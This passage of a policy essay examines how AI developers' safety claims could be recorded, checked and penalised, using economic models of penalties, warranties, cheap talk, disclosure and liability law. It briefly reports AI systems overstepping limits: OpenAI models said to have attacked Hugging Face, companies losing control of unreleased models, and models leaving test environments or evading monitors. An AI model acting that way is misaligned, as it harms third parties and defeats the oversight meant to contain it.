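Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the commitments changed anything, because a company may have promised only what it was already doing. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's normal business practices were closer to the commitments. Measuring the effect of a pledge would require a record of what each company was doing before it signed.

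More recent grades cover a wider range of conduct. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. These grades help compare companies' safety practices, but they combine transparency, research and governance, so a good grade doesn't mean that a particular claim was accurate.

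### What a public record would have to contain

Outsiders could judge developers much better with a public record of their safety claims. Lee and colleagues propose a registry of verified safety cases that would let oversight bodies compare systems and trace changes between versions. A record used to measure accuracy would also have to include unverified claims and claims that later proved false.

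Each entry should begin with the exact words of the claim, its date, and the version of the model and safeguards it covers. It should also state how confident the developer is that the claim will hold, what would count as a failure, who will decide, and when. An entry might read: "In ordinary use between January and June, fewer than 1 in 10,000 of this model's discharge letters will contain a dangerous dose. We are 95% confident. Independent pharmacists will check a random sample of 60,000." If the pharmacists find no dangerous doses, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 20,000, half the claimed limit. A claim like "safe to deploy" can't be scored until somebody adds most of these details.

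The record should also list the evidence behind each claim, including the number of trials and any tests that went badly. If a developer ran five evaluations and reported only the best result, that result deserves less weight than the same result from a single planned test.

Developers shouldn't be able to remove or reword old entries in the record. If a developer changes its mind, the record should show both versions with their dates, so that readers can tell whether the correction was made promptly or only after an accident. The record should also list open questions, such as whether the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had reached the "Critical" threshold. Otherwise a developer could protect its score by never answering them.

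A developer could also improve its score by filling the record with easy claims. To prevent this, the keeper of the record could choose some of the questions and put them to every developer. It could also ask independent forecasters to estimate the same probabilities. A developer's Brier score of 0.01 is unimpressive if outsiders with no access to the model scored 0.005 on the same questions.

Checking the entries requires people with access to the company's internal information. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements cover on-site access, interviews with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Assessors like these could confirm that a claim had failed even when the details had to stay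 secret. Customers also need access to some of the evidence. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues point out that companies building on a frontier model would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which developers don't currently provide.

There will never be enough catastrophes to show whether developers' predictions about them are well calibrated. But developers could also be judged on the smaller claims that those predictions depend on, such as that outside testers won't find a universal jailbreak within three months, that monitors will catch at least 99% of planted attacks, or that a model won't leave its test environment. Developers could make dozens of these claims every year, and most could be checked within months. A developer that is often wrong about them gives people good reason to doubt its estimate of a catastrophe, while one that is usually right deserves somewhat more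 trust. Even then, the rarest risks may depend on something that none of the smaller claims tested.

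## Incentives to claim too much, and to say nothing

A public record of failed claims would make developers more careful only if failed claims hurt them. Economists study this problem with simple models in which a company makes a statement whenever it expects to gain more than it loses. The models leave out honesty and professional pride, which matter a good deal in practice, but they show how large a penalty would have to be to restrain a company that had neither.

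### How large a penalty would have to be

Suppose a developer can win $40 million in extra sales by telling hospitals that its model is safe. Its own staff put the chance of a serious failure at 5%, so the unqualified claim is over-assurance, which means claiming more safety than the evidence supports. If the model fails, a regulator finds out and proves its case half the time, so the developer has a 2.5% chance (0.05 × 0.5) of paying the penalty. The claim becomes unprofitable on average only if the penalty exceeds $1.6 billion ($40 million ÷ 0.025).

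Regulators have occasionally imposed penalties that large. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year, for deceiving users about their control over their personal information. But Facebook had broken a 2012 FTC order, and a company's first misleading claim usually costs it far less, as with Pieces Technologies, which paid nothing. The table shows what the developer in the example would expect to pay under different penalties.

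| Penalty | Amount | Expected cost at a 2.5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, maximum per violation | $1 million | $25,000 |
| New York's RAISE Act, maximum for a later violation | $3 million | $75,000 |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), first violation, model trained with $200 million of computing power | $20 million | $500,000 |
| EU AI Act, maximum for a developer with $20 billion in revenue | $600 million | $15 million |
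| The FTC's fine for Facebook | $5 billion | $125 million |

A $1 million fine wouldn't deter this claim even if the developer were certain to pay it. To reach $1.6 billion under California's unfair competition law, a court would have to count 640,000 violations at $2,500 each. That is conceivable for a claim shown to millions of people, but judges have a lot of discretion over the total.

The required fine is as high as $1.6 billion partly because the regulator waits for the model to fail. If the regulator instead checked the evidence behind one launch claim in five, and caught every unsupported claim it checked, a $200 million penalty would be enough. This is a strong argument for the FTC's approach of requiring companies to have evidence before they make a claim.

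### Harm larger than the company

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that people and companies take too little care when they could cause more harm than they could pay for, because they ignore any loss beyond their assets.

Suppose a developer gains $40 million by calling a model safe, and the model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, 25 times the developer's gain. But if the developer has only $20 billion in assets, its expected loss is at most $20 million, even if courts always hold it liable, so it still gains $20 million on average by making the claim. Raising the legal penalty makes no difference, since the company would already be bankrupt.

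*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes charging developers for this uncovered risk earlier. When a model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the larger harm the developer risked. In the example, the uncovered part of the expected harm is $980 million. If such near misses from the same flaw happen 10% of the time, the court could recover that amount by charging $9.8 billion for each one, which the company could pay. If they happen only 1% of the time, the court would have to charge $98 billion, which again exceeds the company's assets. The proposal therefore works best for dangers that are likely to cause smaller accidents first.

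### Cheap talk

If penalties can't make a developer's statements reliable, buyers might discount those statements. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can verify or enforce it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker's interests differ slightly from the listener's.

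In a common version of their model, the speaker knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Suppose the number is how far a hospital should rely on an AI model, from checking everything (0) to checking nothing (1). The hospital wants to choose exactly the right number. The developer knows that number but wants the hospital to choose one that is 0.1 higher.

An exact report can't be credible. If the hospital believed exact figures, a developer whose true number was 0.5 would report 0.6. The hospital would expect this and mark the figure down, so the developer would exaggerate further. At best, the developer can credibly send one of two vague messages. "Be careful" means that the number is below 0.3, and "It's safe" means that it is between 0.3 and 1. The hospital sets its reliance on the model at the midpoint of the range it hears, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A developer whose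 number is exactly 0.3 would like the hospital to choose 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. Developers below that point prefer the cautious message and those above it prefer the reassuring one, so none of them has a reason to lie.

The more the two sides' interests differ, the less the developer can convey. If it wants the hospital to over-rely by 0.25 or more, its words carry no information. A developer is in that position if it earns $40 million from every model it calls safe, whether the model is good or bad. The model of communication may also explain why a phrase like "safe for general use" can be both vague and honest, since the phrase covers a wide range of AI models that a self-interested seller couldn't credibly tell apart in words.

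### Warranties as signals

A developer can make its words more credible by arranging to lose something if they prove wrong. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered how a qualification can help employers who can't see how able applicants are. It can distinguish the applicants even if it teaches them nothing useful, provided that less able people find it harder to obtain. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, applied similar reasoning to sellers. A warranty costs the seller of a reliable product very little, so buyers can treat a seller's refusal to offer one as evidence that the product is unreliable.

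Suppose a failure under warranty costs the developer $500 million. A developer with a 1% risk of failure expects to pay $5 million, and one with a 10% risk expects to pay $50 million. If offering the warranty brings in $40 million in sales, the safer developer expects to gain $35 million and the riskier one to lose $10 million. Only the safer one offers it, so hospitals can tell the two apart without seeing any test results.

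Only the safer developer would offer the warranty if the payout were between $400 million and $4 billion. Both would offer it with a smaller payout, and neither would with a larger one. A promise to refund the $40 million would cost the riskier developer only $4 million on average, so it would readily make one. The caps on damages in OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms are close to a refund, so buyers would learn very little from even a safety warranty subject to those caps.

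Real warranties don't always follow the theory. Priest (1981), in *A Theory of the Consumer Product Warranty*, examined 62 warranties and thought their terms were better explained by sellers covering the losses they can prevent or insure most cheaply and leaving the rest to buyers. That would also explain why AI developers indemnify customers against copyright claims but not against patients' injuries.

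Failures that hit many customers at once cause a more serious problem. Suppose the $500 million warranty covers 200 hospitals at $2.5 million each. If their failures are independent, the riskier developer pays about 20 claims, or $50 million. But the hospitals all use the same model, so one flaw could affect them all. If they all fail together or not at all, the riskier developer has a 10% chance of owing $500 million and otherwise owes nothing. If it has only $100 million in assets, it expects to pay $10 million and can profitably offer the same warranty as its safer rival. Hospitals would see two identical warranties, but the riskier developer could pay only a fifth of what it owed if the model failed.

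A warranty also shows only what the developer believes. A company that estimates its risk at 1% when it is really 10% will offer the warranty in good faith. Among developers who know little about their own models, those offering the most generous guarantees may simply be the most optimistic. Insured guarantees help only with failures common enough for an insurer to price.

A hospital pays for protection against its own losses. It has little reason to pay extra for a warranty that covers strangers someone might use the same model to attack. A developer could therefore offer its customers generous warranties while spending almost nothing on the danger that worries the public most.

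### Do people punish confident mistakes?

Damage to reputation could partly replace a fine. If a failure also cost the developer in the first example $500 million in business, the developer's expected loss would be $25 million before any penalty, and the penalty would need to exceed only $600 million. How much this helps depends on whether audiences turn against speakers who were confident and wrong.

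*Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and Hastie, 2007) reports two experiments in which people judged witnesses' testimony. Confident witnesses seemed more credible at first. When part of the testimony proved wrong, witnesses who had been confident about that part lost more credibility than those who had been unsure of it, and the less confident witness could end up more credible overall. Witnesses who had hesitated over the detail that proved wrong seemed to know the limits of their knowledge, and Tenney and colleagues concluded that people care about calibration.

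*Cheap Talk and Credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) reports two studies of how confidence affects advisers' credibility. In the first, participants learned how accurate each adviser had been. Confidence helped accurate advisers, but participants gave low ratings to those who were confident and inaccurate. In the second, information about accuracy was unavailable or participants had to pay for it, and confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were right. Participants were also less interested in buying an adviser's track record when the adviser sounded confident, so confidence reduced the checking that would have exposed inaccurate advisers.

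*Confidence as an Expression of Commitment*, by Vullioud, Clément, Scott-Phillips and Mercier (2017), comes closest to the idea that an assurance is more than a forecast. Participants received the same advice from a confident and an unconfident speaker, and tended to trust the confident one. After learning that the advice was wrong, they trusted the unconfident one more. In other experiments, participants believed some speakers because they were confident and others for a different reason, such as competence. When both were wrong, the speakers believed for their confidence lost more trust. Participants seemed to treat confidence as a commitment for which the speaker is accountable, which is roughly Peirce's view of assertion.

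The penalty also depends on how speakers express their confidence. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) found that once overconfident speakers' poor performance came out, people thought less of those who had put their confidence into words. Speakers who had shown it only through their manner still did better than cautious ones. A confident manner is hard to prove false. A polished demonstration or a reassuring product name might give a developer the same advantage, although the experiments were about individuals, not companies.

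Recent experiments with AI give similar results. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers included first-person doubts, participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala and colleagues found that even a few confidently wrong answers damaged people's trust in a system, and that trust was slow to return. Both studies concern the wording of individual answers, not a company's claims about its product, but they suggest that people adjust their reliance sensibly when they can see hedges or errors.

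Those conditions hold for a model's everyday mistakes, which a hospital may notice within weeks, but not for severe risks. Almost nobody outside the company can tell whether "this model can't help build a weapon" is accurate, so audiences are in the position of Sah and colleagues' second group, for whom confidence was persuasive.

Markets seem to punish companies more for harming some victims than others. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied 585 companies that US regulators had pursued over misstated accounts, and found that lost reputation cost them over 7.5 times as much as all their legal penalties. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as they faced in legal penalties, so little of the loss could be attributed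 to reputation. Investors who have been lied to can demand better terms next time, but the neighbours of a polluting factory usually weren't doing business with it. If AI follows this pattern, reputation will protect a developer's customers much better than it protects strangers.

### When saying nothing is safer

A drawback of making statements more expensive is that companies can respond by making fewer of them. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, studied 827 lawsuits over companies' disclosures to investors and found that the companies disclosed less after being sued. Conversely, Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) found that technology and drug companies published more forecasts after Congress protected companies from most investor lawsuits over honest forecasts in 1995.

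An objection to SB 53 is that its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk may lead a cautious lawyer to tell staff to avoid the subject. The problem is worse for warnings, which earn the company nothing. If a statement carries a 2.5% chance of a $1 million fine, its expected cost is $25,000. That may be too little to deter an exaggeration that brings in $40 million in sales, but it could stop a researcher from publishing a blog post about a worrying test.

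A developer that has to say something can be vague. "We take safety extremely seriously" is hard to prove false and commits the developer to almost nothing. Grossman's work offers some hope that buyers would see through this. Suppose three developers have risks of 1%, 5% and 10%, and each could prove its figure. If all three are silent, buyers assume the average, about 5.3%, so the safest developer does better by publishing. The average for the remaining two is then 7.5%, so the developer with a 5% risk publishes too, and buyers can work out that the silent one has the highest risk.

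People don't infer bad news from silence as reliably as the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had one player see a secret number and decide whether to show it to another player, who then guessed it. Players who wanted a high guess tended to hide low numbers, and the guessers weren't suspicious enough of silence. Buyers of AI have an extra difficulty because a silent developer might be hiding a bad result or might never have run the test.

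A developer can exploit that uncertainty by not testing. Suppose a $1 million test would reliably detect the flaw that gives the model its 5% chance of failure, and that the developer would cancel the launch if it found the flaw. Testing then costs $1 million plus a 5% chance of losing $40 million in sales, an expected total of $3 million. If the law punishes only knowing falsehoods, the untested developer expects to pay nothing, because it didn't know. If the law also requires a reasonable basis for the claim, not knowing is no defence, and testing becomes worthwhile once the penalty exceeds $120 million, because the expected penalty (2.5% of the full amount) is then more than $3 million. That threshold is far above SB 53's maximum but much less than the $1.6 billion needed to stop the developer from making the claim at all.

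*The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* describes a federal draft under which smaller developers would be liable for knowingly false statements. This standard would spare developers who are honestly mistaken, but it would also give small developers a reason not to check their claims too closely.

Companies sometimes appear to respond to legal risk by learning less. In 2025, current and former Meta employees told Congress that company lawyers had screened, and sometimes blocked, internal research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta disputes this. Karnofsky argues that Anthropic's old pause triggers discouraged staff from declaring a model dangerous, which is the same temptation without the legal risk.

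### Requiring developers to speak

The main reply on behalf of SB 53 is that large developers can't stay silent, because they have to publish a framework and a report with each new model. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the think tank American Enterprise Institute on the California, New York and Illinois laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. If developers have to speak anyway, a penalty for false statements should mostly make those statements more accurate.

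This answers the objection for the required documents but not for interviews, podcasts and research posts, where staff often make their frankest remarks but remain free to say nothing. For these, the act's defenders have to rely on its exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The exception should protect an engineer who says in an interview that a test result worries her, even if the result later turns out to be harmless. But she, or her employer's lawyer, has to trust the exception before she speaks. AI companies also had commercial reasons to play down the risk of catastrophe long before the act, so it's hard to tell how much less they say because of it.

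Mandatory disclosure can make the testing problem worse. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, showed that a seller forced to publish any test results may prefer not to test. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect a seller that publishes no results of hiding a bad one, so the seller has little to lose by testing and can publish the result if it is good. When the law requires disclosure, buyers can believe a seller that says it has no results. SB 53 partly avoids this problem because a developer has to carry out the assessments it describes in its framework, although it still chooses how many to describe.

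A more direct solution is to make someone other than the developer responsible for testing. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders that AI companies had "not been fully transparent" about losing control of unreleased models, and asked for mandatory, independent audits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

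Lawmakers could also reward disclosure. The RISE Act, which Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would give developers conditional protection from lawsuits if they published information about how they trained and specified their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). The US telecommunications agency NTIA had already asked, in *Liability Rules and Standards*, whether safe harbours could stop liability from stifling honest research. Narrow protection for people who publish dangerous findings seems sensible, but a shield against injury claims is much harder to justify because it weakens the developer's reason to fix the problems it discloses.

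### Liability whatever the developer said

All these incentives to keep quiet come from tying penalties to developers' statements. SB 53 was designed to do this instead of imposing liability for harm. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that when Senator Wiener announced the bill's amendments, he ended one message with "No liability".

The draft SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, takes the opposite approach. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Sara Jacobs, one of its three sponsors, said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that they had designed it so that "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise".

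Under a rule like this, a developer can't reduce its liability to third parties by keeping quiet, and it gains by testing. Suppose a flaw has a 5% chance of causing $200 million of harm to third parties. The developer expects to pay $10 million whether it has called the model safe, called it risky or said nothing. A $1 million test that lets it find and cheaply fix the flaw saves it about $9 million. The same test would save it nothing under a law that punishes only knowing falsehoods.

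Hugging Face would clearly benefit, because under the SAFE AI Act's approach it wouldn't matter what OpenAI had said about sandboxes. The hospital patient is less certain to benefit, because a court might not regard a wrong dose in a letter as an action the model took against somebody. An attack that a terrorist planned with a model's help is a harder case still. The model would have done what its user intended, so the answer could depend on whose intentions count.

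The rule has two weaknesses that no wording would fix. A developer with $20 billion in assets still can't pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe. And although developers no longer gain by staying silent before an accident, they might gain by staying silent afterwards, since a victim who never learns which company's model attacked them can't sue. The bill's other provisions would partly address both problems by requiring developers to report incidents, putting government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, and letting the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

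Other lawmakers are considering liability to third parties. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported in October that Representative Lori Trahan had drafted a CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls in Europe for liability rules, after incidents that raised the question of who should be responsible for harm during testing, before a product is on sale.

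None of this is law yet. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, released its text as a discussion draft on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. If Congress passed it, the Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost at once, but most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start.
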